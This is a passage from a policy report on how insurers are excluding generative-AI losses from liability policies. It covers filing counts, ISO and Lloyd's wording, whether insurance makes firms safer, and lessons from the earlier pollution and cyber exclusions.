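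Finally, common wording helps layers of insurance cover the same risks. Suppose the roofer has a $1 million general liability policy and a $2 million umbrella policy above it, and a court awards an injured tenant $3 million after a chatbot's error brings down a roof. If neither policy excludes AI, the two insurers pay the whole award. If only the umbrella policy excludes it, the roofer owes $2 million, even though the combined limits equal the award.

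This kind of mismatch may already be common. Insuraviews found that about 40 percent of generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, and its presenters expected the insurers of the policies beneath them to follow. An insurer whose reinsurer excludes AI losses also has a strong incentive to copy the exclusion into its customers' policies, because otherwise it would bear those losses alone.

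### How far insurers depart from ISO's wording

These advantages led many lawyers and regulators to assume that insurers' policies were nearly identical. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, tested that assumption for homeowners insurance in *Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies* (2011). He compared insurers' policies, provision by provision, with ISO's standard homeowners form, HO3, and found that they differed radically on many important provisions. Some departures gave customers more cover than ISO's form did, but a substantial majority gave them less. Schwarcz also found that shoppers had little chance of discovering these differences before buying a policy.

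The study weakens any claim that ISO decides what American policies cover. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeats an estimate that ISO forms "underpin" roughly 82 percent of American property and casualty policies. That could be true even if most of the insurers had rewritten important parts of ISO's text, for example by deleting an exception or widening a definition.

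Schwarcz's results for homeowners insurance may not carry over fully to general liability. Businesses are more likely than homeowners to have several layers of cover that need to match, or customers who demand a standard policy. Both pressures should keep commercial insurers closer to ISO's wording.

In the early AI filings, insurers' definitions of generative AI generally align with ISO's, according to the Insuraviews presenters. But some filings specifically name large language models, image generators and autonomous agents, and Berkley ignored ISO's approach altogether. If AI exclusions develop as homeowners policies did, insurers will start from ISO's text and many will make it harsher.

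### What the filing counts measure

Analysts have used several figures to show how quickly AI exclusions are spreading, and each measures a different stage.

| Figure | Stage | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,078 | Filed | State-level records of generative AI exclusions, to July 31, 2026 | Trades Coverage, in Rosanes |
| 2,369 | In force | Records in that count for forms that insurers could already use | Trades Coverage, in Rosanes |
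| More than 60 | Filed | Property and casualty insurers seeking AI exclusions in 2026 | CSIS |
| Over 80% | Approved | Large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses | The Information, in CSIS and PYMNTS |
| Over 41% approved, under 1% disapproved | Approved | Generative AI exclusions filed from January 1 to April 21, 2026 | Insuraviews, in Big "I" |

The count of 4,078 is easy to misread because an insurer that files one exclusion in 40 states creates at least 40 records. The average is about 82 records per jurisdiction, excluding Minnesota. Large insurance groups also own several companies that may each file separately, so a few dozen groups filing almost everywhere could account for the whole total.

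Insuraviews' data supports this explanation. Seven insurers made over 60 percent of the AI exclusion filings it examined, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 percent. The presenters said this looked like "a coordinated market adjustment", but insurers that all started from ISO's wording would produce the same pattern without coordinating.

Trades Coverage found no filings before mid-2025 and a peak of 413 in February 2026. Nearly all the records (3,955) are for kinds of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. The 1,709 records not in force could include filings that regulators were still reviewing, had rejected or had approved for a later date.

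The two approval rates probably differ because they have different denominators. The Information reported on April 23, 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests, which CSIS describes as coming from subsidiaries of large insurers. PYMNTS links the figure to Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers and says Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. It does not give the number of requests, so the percentage could represent few decisions or many.

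Insuraviews' 41 percent approval figure seems to be a share of all the AI exclusions filed in the period, including many that regulators had not yet decided. If regulators approved 41 percent and rejected less than 1 percent, they approved about 98 percent of the filings they ruled on. That rate may overstate how easily the exclusions passed, because insurers facing objections often withdraw or rewrite their forms before the regulator formally rejects them.

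None of these figures is a count of policies. An insurer with one form in force might attach it to 100,000 customers' policies or to none. AIG, for example, appears in the lists of insurers filing AI exclusions alongside companies that may attach them to every renewal. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* summarizes a Financial Times report that AIG had told Illinois regulators it expected generative AI claims to increase. But AIG has said that it has no current plans to use the exclusion, according to CSIS.

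Reports often blur the distinction between filing records and policies. In September, Rosanes wrote under the headline that ISO's exclusion was "already on thousands of CGL policies" (commercial general liability). The article's evidence was the 2,369 records in force, which do not show that any policy contains the exclusion. The headline may well be true, since one large insurer using the form for small businesses would be enough to reach that number, but the filing data cannot confirm it.

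Some evidence suggests that insurers have begun attaching the forms. The trade report *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* quotes Gallagher as finding that the exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies, but gives no number. In the same report, Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co says the 2026 renewals will give the first real indication of how widely insurers intend to use them. Lam told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting Verisk's own forms. By January 2027, nearly every annual policy will have come up for renewal since the forms became available.

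The counts also miss some exclusions. Trades Coverage used filings by licensed insurers, so its figures leave out surplus lines, where Rosanes thinks exclusion activity is likely even wider. An insurer that relies on ISO's own filing may leave no separate record. Fenwick says insurers are revising their forms as well as adding exclusions, and warns that cover may be eroding quietly. For example, an insurer could narrow the definition of "professional services" so that advice from a chatbot no longer qualifies, and a search for new AI exclusions would not find that change.

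### London's model clauses

London has its own system of standard wording. Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates insure risks, and its insurers write a large share of American surplus lines business. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that manage the syndicates, publishes model clauses that any insurer in the market can use. British regulators do not approve commercial policy wording in advance, so the clauses do not have to go through anything like ISO's multistate filing.

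The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) describes its model clauses as "purely illustrative" and says insurers and customers are free to change them. It also does not enforce its intellectual property rights in the clauses, as it stated when it updated one on American terrorism insurance. ISO, by contrast, sells its wording to subscribers.

The clauses go into a searchable database called the Lloyd's Wordings Repository, where the Lloyd's Market Association marks each one as active, archived or withdrawn. Specialist panels draft some of the clauses. In August 2026, a panel on North American reinsurance published a model agreement for "clash" cover, which pays an insurer when one event leads to claims under several of its policies. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause that kind of loss.

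The London insurance market was slower than ISO to produce a common AI exclusion. A list of Lloyd's Market Association bulletins includes six from late July to late October 2025, when American insurers were starting to file ISO's forms. None concerned AI, though one announced a model exclusion for greenwashing (misleading claims about environmental performance).

By April 2026, the association's Wordings Forum was discussing the subject. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the forum by a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, covered how to define AI, what wording insurers were already trying and how an absolute exclusion might work. It also covered questions for the proposal form, which customers fill in when applying for insurance. Such questions would give insurers some of the information about customers' AI use that the 2025 survey found missing and that ISO's exclusions do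 not collect.

Lloyd's can also make exclusions mandatory. It has required insurers in its market to exclude certain losses from state-backed cyberattacks, and the association checks whether insurers' own clauses comply. ISO cannot impose such a requirement on its subscribers, so an AI exclusion required by Lloyd's could spread through its market faster than CG 40 47 has spread in the United States.

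## How can insurance wording change what a company does?

An insurance policy can change who pays when AI causes harm and make payment depend on what the company did beforehand, but it can't forbid the company from using AI. Insurers also influence customers by setting prices, refusing coverage and giving advice, and ISO's drafters control little of that.

### What the form does and what the underwriter does

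Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways liability insurers act like regulators. Insurers set prices by risk, choose their customers, design contracts, manage claims, advise on preventing losses, pay for research and education, and deal with public officials. Standard wording is part of contract design and also guides the staff who handle claims. Each insurer's own underwriters and engineers do most of the rest.

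Insurance pricing works somewhat like a tax on risk, a comparison the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make in an article for the Cato Institute. A safety regulation applies to everyone, but an insurer that charges careful customers less lets each customer decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Car insurers, for example, often gave a 20 percent discount to owners who installed LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. To do the same for AI, an insurer would have to know which customers check the AI's work. ISO's loss costs are averages over many firms, so they don't show this.

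An insurance form can set conditions, which are things the customer must do in order to collect, and these can spare the insurer from having to monitor the customer. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, points out that an insurer can refuse to pay if it finds, after an accident, that the customer skipped a stated precaution. In theory, this motivates the customer as much as a discount would. For example, an insurer could cover AI-written advertisements only if an employee had read them before publication, and it would need to investigate only when somebody sued. ISO's exclusions contain no condition of this kind.

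Application questions combine standard wording with the underwriter's judgment. An insurer can accept customers' answers at face value and investigate only the few who later make claims. If it finds a material falsehood that it relied on, it can cancel the policy retroactively. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as a cheap way to keep applicants honest, though they acknowledge that an insurer could ask vague questions to give itself an excuse to cancel later. Fenwick expects 2026 renewals to bring new application questions and closer underwriting scrutiny.

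Refusal is mostly the underwriter's decision. Turning down the whole account, unlike attaching an exclusion, leaves the customer without a certificate to show.

Insurers have to pay people to give advice and carry out inspections. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warning labels, and pollution underwriters send engineers to see how a client built its landfill. A policy form can reserve the right to inspect, as AmGUARD's does, but this does not ensure that the insurer will inspect.

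### When customers and lenders ask for proof

Insurance wording can influence a company much more when another party requires the insurance. Landlords, general contractors and corporate customers often require it in their contracts, and Reed Smith warns that a company that doesn't meet this requirement may be in breach.

Lenders' insurance requirements had a strong effect after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recounts that insurers lost $32.5 billion and then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Because bank loans often required that cover, major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped, and the government had to provide subsidized insurance. Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, uses the episode to warn about sudden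 AI exclusions. As with the oil tankers, the comparison holds only if lenders ask specifically for AI cover.

Some large companies have started to ask their AI suppliers to carry insurance against AI risks. *Covering AI* (Dawson, 2026) quotes a Fortune 100 company's contract that requires the supplier to buy "insurance coverage for AI-related risks", including claims over bias, invented answers, copyright and regulatory penalties. Such contracts often demand limits above $10 million per claim. Dawson writes for Armilla, which sells this insurance, and describes contracts that Armilla has reviewed, so the article shows that the clauses exist but not how common they are. The suppliers in its examples include a video-generation platform with about $200 million in revenue and makers of hiring software, the largest with $3.5 billion or more.

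These contracts also regulate the suppliers directly. Common terms require annual compliance testing and the customer's written approval before any change to the AI system, and they let the customer audit the system for two years after the contract ends. If the suppliers become more careful, the audits may explain more of the improvement than the insurance does.

*The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, from the law firm Honigman, explains why a certificate of insurance is not enough for companies buying AI tools. Most AI suppliers cap what they will pay at 12 months of fees, so a customer paying $100,000 a year can recover at most $100,000, and the supplier may not even have insurance to cover that amount. If the supplier adds the customer to its policy as an additional insured, the policy's AI exclusions still apply to the customer. Honigman advises customers to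 confirm that the policy covers AI and to make AI-specific insurance a condition of the contract. If many customers did this, suppliers with AI exclusions would start to lose business, and CSIS's claim that uninsurable activity is in effect prohibited would become more plausible for those suppliers.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurance often reduces carelessness, although economists traditionally thought it had the opposite effect. The paper contends that insurers know more about accidents than the government does. A court hears only what the parties bring to it, and an agency may inspect only a small sample of what it regulates, but insurers collect data on many policyholders and lose money if they misjudge the risk.

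Ben-Shahar and Logue give two main reasons why insurers would want fewer accidents, even though accidents are why people buy insurance. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and attract customers from its rivals. And once a customer has paid for the year, the insurer keeps the money it saves when an accident does not happen.

A study of fuel storage tanks examined a change in the law that forced tank owners to move from government cleanup funds to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Accidents fell by more than 20 percent. The study estimated that this prevented 3,000 leaks in Michigan alone over eight years and saved $400 million in cleanup costs.

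Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They agree that insurers work against moral hazard, but point out that insurance created the problem. If cover makes a firm careless and an inspection makes it careful again, the firm is only as careful as it would have been without insurance. They call that damage control, and think insurers rarely achieve much more.

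Competition is one obstacle. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that an insurer may spend money making a customer safer, only for a rival that spent nothing to offer the customer a lower premium the next year.

The study of fuel tanks does not settle the disagreement, because it compared private insurance with government funds, and owners were covered under both. Abraham and Schwarcz could accept all its results and still ask how careful the owners would have been without cover.

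Directors' and officers' insurance fits Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument less well. Baker and Griffith (2006), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, expected insurers to supervise how their clients were run, since bad management leads to shareholder suits. According to Insurance Journal's *Should D&O insurers have a loss prevention role?* (2007), Baker and Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others and found almost no such supervision. The insurers did not monitor governance during the policy or manage defense costs once a client was sued. This is partly because managers buy this insurance for self-serving reasons, with the company's money, and presumably have little wish to pay for a supervisor.

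Berkley's AI exclusion applies to the same kind of policy. If Berkley never supervised its clients' use of AI, the exclusion removes no supervision. It may even make managers more cautious, because they are the ones who lose protection, though they may also just switch insurers.

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers can change their practices when a risk threatens them directly. Miazad, in *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors*, finds that they have begun to monitor how clients deal with climate change, which endangers the insurance industry's own finances. Correlated AI losses could give insurers a similar motive, but only if they still cover AI.

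Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers may profit from danger. They give the example of ransomware, where insurers' payments fund further attacks, which increase demand for insurance. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately increase risk.

Both sides mostly discuss insurers that have agreed to pay. In Ben-Shahar and Logue's account, insurers coach and inspect because accidents cost them money. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has little reason to do either. If the roofer's policy includes CG 40 48, the roofer is in the situation Abraham and Schwarcz use as their baseline, where the threat of a lawsuit is the main financial reason to be careful. The effect of an exclusion on safety therefore depends on how well that threat makes uninsured companies careful.

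### Trout's framework

Trout's 2025 paper tries to explain why insurers sometimes reduce harm and sometimes fail to. It defines a "net regulatory effect" as insurance bringing a firm closer to the right level of care than it would be uninsured, even after allowing for moral hazard.

Trout argues that if courts worked perfectly and uninsured firms were rational, well informed and able to pay for any harm, those firms would already take every precaution worth its cost, and an insurer could not improve on that. Insurers can therefore help only where something distorts a firm's incentives. Trout's examples include having too few assets to pay for harm, competitive pressure against spending on safety, customers who cannot see how safe a product is, overconfidence, and the hope of a government rescue.

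Another distortion arises when a precaution benefits other people. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses beside it, but its owner has no financial reason to consider that benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street does.

The distortions create room for improvement. Whether insurers use it depends on four things:

- **The policyholder.** Insurers make more effort with large commercial customers than with consumers and small businesses, because advising each customer costs money. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention.
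- **The risk.** When a risk is new but modest, an insurer can sell a little cover and wait for claims to teach it the price. It can't do that with catastrophes, so it either studies them in advance or refuses to cover them. Liability insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid blame, as some cyber insurers have done, which leaves the danger unchanged. Trout thinks clear, strict liability makes that less tempting.
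- **The insurer.** Specialists do better than generalists, and mutuals, which their customers own, do best. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and uses the results to set prices.
- **The market.** An insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit from its safety work. But if courts judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, a monopoly insurer may prefer that the industry's standards stay low.

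Trout cites one study that found insurance against frequent, minor pollution made firms behave worse, and another that found at best a weak benefit. The studies Trout cites on oil spills and leaking storage tanks found that insurance reduced harm.

Nearly every factor in Trout's framework suggests that a roofer's general liability insurer would do little safety work, even if it kept covering AI. The customer is small, the insurer sells to many trades, rivals compete for the business, and most possible AI losses are modest. The framework predicts much more safety work from insurers covering catastrophic harm by the few companies building the most advanced models, though Trout thinks the government would have to require that coverage. Trout does not try to estimate the size of these effects.

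### An example in numbers

Suppose a company earns $250,000 a year from using AI. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that the AI will cause outsiders a $10 million loss for which the company is liable. Checking the AI's work would cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 percent. The company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average result.

The check is worth doing because it costs $60,000 and cuts the average harm from $200,000 a year (2 percent of $10 million) to $100,000. Whether the company pays for the check depends on how much of the loss it would bear.

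If a loss occurs, one firm may be able to pay the whole $10 million, but a firm with only $3 million in assets would pay everything it has and leave the victims $7 million short.

| Insurance | Firm that can pay in full | Firm with $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Silent cover, no charge for AI | Skips the check, earns $250,000 | Skips the check, earns $250,000 |
| (b) AI exclusion | Checks, because it earns $90,000 with the check and $50,000 without | Skips the check, because it earns $160,000 with it and $190,000 without |
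| (c) Cover at a fair price, on condition that the firm checks | Checks, earns $90,000 | Would earn $90,000, so it prefers to stay uninsured and earn $190,000 |

Under silent cover, the insurer pays the whole loss, assuming the policy's limit is high enough. This creates moral hazard, because checking would cost either firm $60,000 and save it nothing.

Under the exclusion, the solvent firm faces the loss itself, so it pays for the check, which halves the average harm. Any victims still receive full payment. The thin firm skips the check because it would save the firm only 1 percent of $3 million, or $30,000, which is less than the check costs. The average harm stays at $200,000 a year. The firm pays $60,000 of that on average, and victims bear the other $140,000, which the insurer would previously have paid.

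A firm with $8 million falls between them. The check saves it $80,000, so it runs the check, but victims would still be $2 million short after a loss. An exclusion can thus make a firm more careful, leave victims with less compensation, or do both. In this example, the exclusion makes the check worthwhile only for firms with more than $6 million in assets.

The exclusion's effect also depends on the policy limit. If the solvent firm's silent cover had a limit of $1 million, like many small-business policies, the firm would already bear $9 million of the loss and have reason to check, so the exclusion would not change its behavior. Shavell shows the same effect with a $100,000 liability and a $1,000 precaution that reduces its probability from 10 to 7 percent. Someone with full cover skips the precaution, but someone with only $60,000 of cover takes it because it reduces their expected uninsured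 loss by $1,200. The exclusion changes incentives more for small losses that the policy would have paid in full. The roofer's defamation suit could easily be one of these, and reading an advertisement before publishing it costs very little.

Fair cover in case (c) costs $100,000, the average loss once the firm checks. The solvent firm earns $90,000 with or without it. A real solvent firm would probably buy it, since most owners dislike the risk of a $10 million bill. The thin firm is $100,000 a year better off without cover, because the policy would mainly protect its victims from losses it could never pay. It will buy cover only if someone requires it to. A law could do that, or a customer whose business brings the firm more than $100,000 a year in profit.

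Shavell similarly concludes that requiring insurance can make firms with too few assets at stake more careful, if the insurer can see the precautions they take. If it can't, forbidding insurance may work better, because the firm then at least risks the assets it has. An AI exclusion resembles a private version of that ban, although the customer can look for cover elsewhere.

The experts disagree about whether AI insurers will be able to see those precautions. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to rely on questionnaires and to set prices largely by a customer's revenue or industry, as cyber insurers have tended to do. Trout replies that AI systems are cheap to test for faults, and that even crude prices discourage excessive use if they rise with how much AI a company uses.

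The numbers partly support both arguments. If both firms must hold cover and the insurer cannot tell whether they check, it charges each $200,000 regardless, so neither pays for the check, as Schwarcz and Wolff would expect. But if the AI earned only $150,000 a year, both firms would stop using it. That is the right result because, even with the check, the expected harm and the cost of the check total $160,000. Without insurance, the thin firm would keep using the AI and make $90,000 a year.

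## What happened when standard forms excluded pollution and computer losses?

ISO's AI exclusions are too new to have much history, but standard general liability forms have excluded new kinds of loss before. Drafters first excluded pollution in 1970 and computer data in 2001, so insurers, courts and customers have had decades to react to both changes.

### The first pollution exclusion

Until 1966, the standard general liability policy covered harm "caused by accident". The rating bureaus that drafted it, ISO's predecessors, then changed "accident" to "occurrence", which included harm from ongoing exposure as long as the policyholder neither expected nor intended it. This helped companies such as a manufacturer whose solvents had seeped unnoticed into neighbors' wells for years.

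By 1970 the public was more worried about industrial waste, and the bureaus withdrew some of this cover. Their committees, made up mostly of executives from the larger insurers, drafted an exclusion for harm from releases of smoke, chemicals, waste and other pollutants, with an exception for releases that were "sudden and accidental". Ballard and Manus (1990) note in *Clearing Muddy Waters* that many smaller insurers used the wording but knew little about how the committees had arrived at it.

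The pollution exclusion spread quickly because insurers had little choice but to use it. The bureaus introduced it in 1970 through mandatory endorsements, according to *The Sudden and Accidental Pollution Coverage Myth* by IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works. By 1973 it was in the standard policy, so every customer had it by default. ISO's AI exclusions, by contrast, are still optional endorsements.

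In 1971, New York deliberately used an insurance form as environmental policy by passing a law that required the pollution exclusion in policies sold to commercial and industrial companies. The legislative history contains essentially the moral hazard argument that a company might continue to pollute if it could buy protection for the price of a premium, but might stop if it had to bear the full penalty itself.

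The words "sudden and accidental" then caused more than a decade of lawsuits. Insurers argued that a release had to be brief to be sudden, while customers argued that it only had to be unexpected. In one case, the city of Jacksonville dumped industrial waste for six years on land owned by Henry Claussen, whose insurer refused to pay when the federal government made a claim against him. The Georgia Supreme Court sided with Claussen in 1989, noting that people say "Suddenly, it's spring" without meaning that spring is short. Other courts accepted the insurers' reading.

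An insurance executive quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Evolution of the Environmental Risk Market* (2010) says most of these pollution exclusions did not hold up in court. If so, an exclusion that nearly every policy contained for 12 years removed much less cover than its drafters had hoped.

### The "absolute" exclusion

In 1980, ISO proposed dropping the "sudden and accidental" exception. PLUS's *Claims Made Bites* (2025), a column for professional liability insurers, quotes October 1984 minutes of an ISO committee that wanted a "total pollution exclusion". Insurers began adding the new exclusion by endorsement in early 1985, and by 1986 it was part of ISO's standard form.

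The pollution exclusion applied to harm from any "actual, alleged or threatened" release of pollutants. ISO defined a pollutant as "any solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant", according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *What Is a Pollutant*. The exclusion, which insurers called "absolute", was limited to certain places and activities, such as the customer's own premises and waste sites. ISO soon added an exception for smoke from an accidental fire, and in 1988 it offered a separate "total" exclusion without the limits on place.

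The definition of a pollutant, read literally, includes things that few people would call pollution. In *American States v. Koloms* (1997), a faulty furnace in a commercial building leaked carbon monoxide and made several employees ill. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that the wording seemed clear but said it was "troubled" by its breadth, as Business Insurance's *Illinois Court Narrows Pollution Exclusion* (1997) reported. The court limited the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution, so the insurer had to cover the furnace claims.

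A year later, Florida's Supreme Court applied the same kind of exclusion as written. An architect's blueprint machine had spilled ammonia inside an office building, and the court held that the policy did not cover the resulting claims. PropertyCasualty360's *Absolute Pollution Exclusion* (2008) describes courts as split into two camps along these lines. Meeks (2009), in *The Pollution Delusion*, quotes an Alabama court that reviewed all the precedents and found "an absolute fragmentation of authority".

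Courts were still interpreting the pollution exclusion this year. Two companies that had operated a medical sterilization plant near Chicago faced mass claims over ethylene oxide, a gas the plant had released for more than 30 years. They argued that the emissions were not traditional pollution because regulators had permitted them. Bloomberg Law's *Insurers Score Decisive Win in Illinois on Pollution Exclusion* (2026) reports that the Illinois Supreme Court rejected this argument in January. A federal appeals court applied the ruling in March, so the companies will probably have to pay tens of millions of dollars in legal costs themselves.

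Courts could also split over ISO's AI wording. In a state like Illinois, a court might limit it to harms characteristic of generative AI, such as an invented accusation, and not apply it when a contractor's AI tool adds up a column of figures incorrectly. A Florida court would be more likely to apply the words as ISO wrote them. Two contractors with identical forms could therefore have different cover for decades.

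### Where polluters bought insurance instead

When ISO removed the "sudden and accidental" exception, a replacement already existed in environmental impairment liability policies, which insurers had introduced in 1974 and which became generally available in 1982. These policies covered gradual pollution but paid only for claims brought during the policy year. The old general liability policies covered damage that happened during the policy year, even if the claim came 20 years later.

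ISO told state regulators in 1980 that customers would be able to buy a companion policy covering both sudden and gradual pollution. But insurers were leaving the specialist market by the time the absolute exclusion arrived. The number of insurers offering cover for sudden pollution rose from 35 in 1982 to 42 in 1984, then fell to 31 in 1986, according to *Hazardous Waste* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

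Most of the insurers that remained sold pollution cover only as a favor to existing clients. GAO's *Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987) found only one insurance group, AIG, actively marketing it. AIG sold at most about $12.5 million of cover a year to any one customer. It had approved about 2,000 applicants over the previous year, but only 400 bought a policy, perhaps because of the price or the narrow terms. At the time, more than 100,000 American companies produced or handled hazardous substances.

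Insurers blamed the shortage on new environmental laws and on courts that had made them pay for losses they never meant to cover. Their critics told GAO that insurers had caused much of the trouble themselves by selling policies too cheaply in the early 1980s, to invest the premiums at high interest rates, and then cutting back when the claims arrived. Reinsurers had also begun to withdraw in 1984. AIG said this was why it had cut its maximum cover from $20 million to $10 million, though it later raised the limit again.

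The shortage came when waste companies had to prove that they could pay for accidents in order to operate legally. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring this proof in 1982 from facilities that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. The minimum for sudden accidents was $1 million per incident, and landfills had to show another $3 million for gradual leaks.

This rule made companies depend on insurance in the way CSIS describes when it says uninsurable activities are in effect prohibited. But the EPA also accepted other proof, including a test of the company's own finances. About two-thirds of hazardous waste landfills and similar sites used insurance between 1982 and 1984, but by 1986 most relied on the financial test. Companies with plenty of assets could therefore do without insurance, while smaller ones had to keep looking for it.

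The market for pollution cover recovered slowly. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1994) identified 24 insurers selling some form of it, but most of the companies it surveyed still found it hard to get. Insurers had refused to cover 44 percent of them at least once in the previous decade, usually because the insurer had stopped selling pollution cover. The median price for landfill companies rose from just under $20 per $1,000 of cover in 1986 to more than $25 in 1991.

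The specialist market for pollution cover took years to develop after the 1986 exclusion, but it is now much better established. Jeffrey Stempel, an insurance law professor, told Bloomberg Law that most companies likely to face environmental claims presumably have separate cover, so the Illinois ruling should not affect them much.

### Did companies pollute less?

The effects of the pollution exclusions are hard to evaluate because environmental law changed at the same time. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up contaminated sites regardless of fault. Past and present owners, waste producers and haulers could all be liable, even for waste they had disposed of legally. Any one of them could be made to pay the whole cost.

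Superfund gave companies a strong reason to handle waste more carefully. It was also one of ISO's reasons for writing the absolute exclusion, according to IRMI's *The Elusive Pollution Definition in the CGL Policy*. If companies became more careful after 1986, Superfund, the exclusion and the EPA's rules could all have contributed.

The exclusion also could not change who paid for past pollution. Companies facing Superfund claims searched for general liability policies they had bought in the 1960s and 1970s, and insurers had to honor those policies on their original terms. Fifty of the insurers that answered GAO's survey together reported about 11,900 unresolved pollution claims in the mid-1980s.

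Akey and Appel (2020) studied a Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5.9 percent compared with others, apparently because the companies invested less in pollution controls. A pollution exclusion instead leaves a company with more of the cost of its pollution, so the study is indirect evidence that the exclusions made some companies more careful, though it does not show by how much.

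There is also evidence that the specialist insurers improved conduct. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009), the study of fuel storage tanks that Ben-Shahar and Logue rely on, attributes the fall in leaks to private insurers' prices, which encouraged owners to close or replace old tanks before they leaked. The 1970 and 1986 exclusions involved no such pricing.

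*Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China* (Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, 2024) examined a rule in Shenzhen that required electroplating and circuit board factories to buy pollution insurance. It compared these factories with other industries and with a neighboring city without the rule. Environmental violations fell by 72 percent, or about one per factory every two years, though such results can be difficult to interpret.

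Yet only about half the factories bought the insurance, and those that did committed more violations than the rest. The insurance may have made them careless, or the dirtiest factories may have been the most likely to buy it. Violations fell across the whole group, which suggests that the mandate worked partly through something other than insurance, such as factories expecting closer attention from officials.

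### Computer data and data breaches

The general liability policy pays for damage to "tangible property", and by 2000 courts had begun to disagree about whether that included computer data. That year a federal court in Arizona held in a property insurance case that a company suffered physical damage when a power cut erased its computers' programming. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that AOL's liability insurer did not have to defend the company against customers who said AOL's software had disrupted their computers, because data and software are not tangible.

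In the 2001 edition of its general liability policy, ISO stated that electronic data is not tangible property. In the 2004 edition, it added an exclusion for damages arising from the loss or corruption of electronic data, or from being unable to use it. Both changes were in the standard form itself, so customers received them by default, as they had the pollution exclusions.

Data breaches raised a separate problem under Coverage B, which pays for some invasions of privacy. After hackers stole the personal details of millions of PlayStation users in 2011, Sony asked its general liability insurer, Zurich, to defend it against the resulting lawsuits. A New York judge ruled for Zurich in February 2014 because the hackers, rather than Sony, had published the information. The companies settled while Sony's appeal was pending.

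In May 2014, before courts had settled the matter, ISO introduced endorsements excluding claims over access to or disclosure of confidential or personal information. CG 21 06 applies to Coverages A and B but keeps some cover for bodily injury, CG 21 07 applies to both without that exception, and CG 21 08 applies to Coverage B alone. CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 offer insurers a similar choice for generative AI, but neither includes an exception for bodily injury.

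The 2014 exclusions mattered because some policies without them covered data breaches. In 2016 a federal appeals court required Travelers to defend a medical records company that had accidentally left patients' files open to anyone searching online. A business whose policy did not mention the risk had a reasonable case for cover, as is true of AI today.

### A replacement already on sale

By 2014 a company that lost this cover could buy it elsewhere, which had been much harder for a waste company in 1986. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the growth of cyber insurance to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. Customers who learned of a breach could sue, and companies wanted insurance for the lawsuits. A 2015 study cited in the paper put the average legal cost of a breach at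 $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying victims.

The notification law also made breaches public, which gave insurers information they could use to set prices. Companies rarely had to report other kinds of attack, so most early cyber policies covered only data breaches. Insurers later added cover for lost business and for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. According to a 2021 GAO report, 47 percent of one large broker's clients bought cyber insurance in 2020, up from 26 percent in 2016.

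The general liability exclusions probably helped the cyber insurance market grow by making the gap in companies' cover obvious. They can't have been the main cause, because insurers were selling cyber policies before ISO wrote the exclusions, and breach notification laws gave companies a reason to buy.

### Lloyd's instruction and the Merck case

Lloyd's dealt with silent cyber cover more directly in July 2019, when it instructed its insurers to expressly cover or exclude cyber losses in every policy. The rule applied to property policies from January 1, 2020, and to other kinds of insurance in stages through 2021. The Lloyd's Market Association published model clauses for excluding cyber losses and for keeping limited cover, such as for a fire started by a computer fault.

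British regulators had been pressing insurers on this issue since 2017, partly because of a cyberattack that June. Malicious software called NotPetya, hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, spread around the world within hours. It disabled about 40,000 computers at the drug maker Merck, which estimated its losses at $1.4 billion. Merck claimed on its property insurance, which expressly covered the corruption of computer data.

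The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The United States and Britain had blamed Russia's military for the attack. Merck replied that the exclusion covered armed conflict, and that a drug company far from any battlefield could not have read it as applying to infected software.

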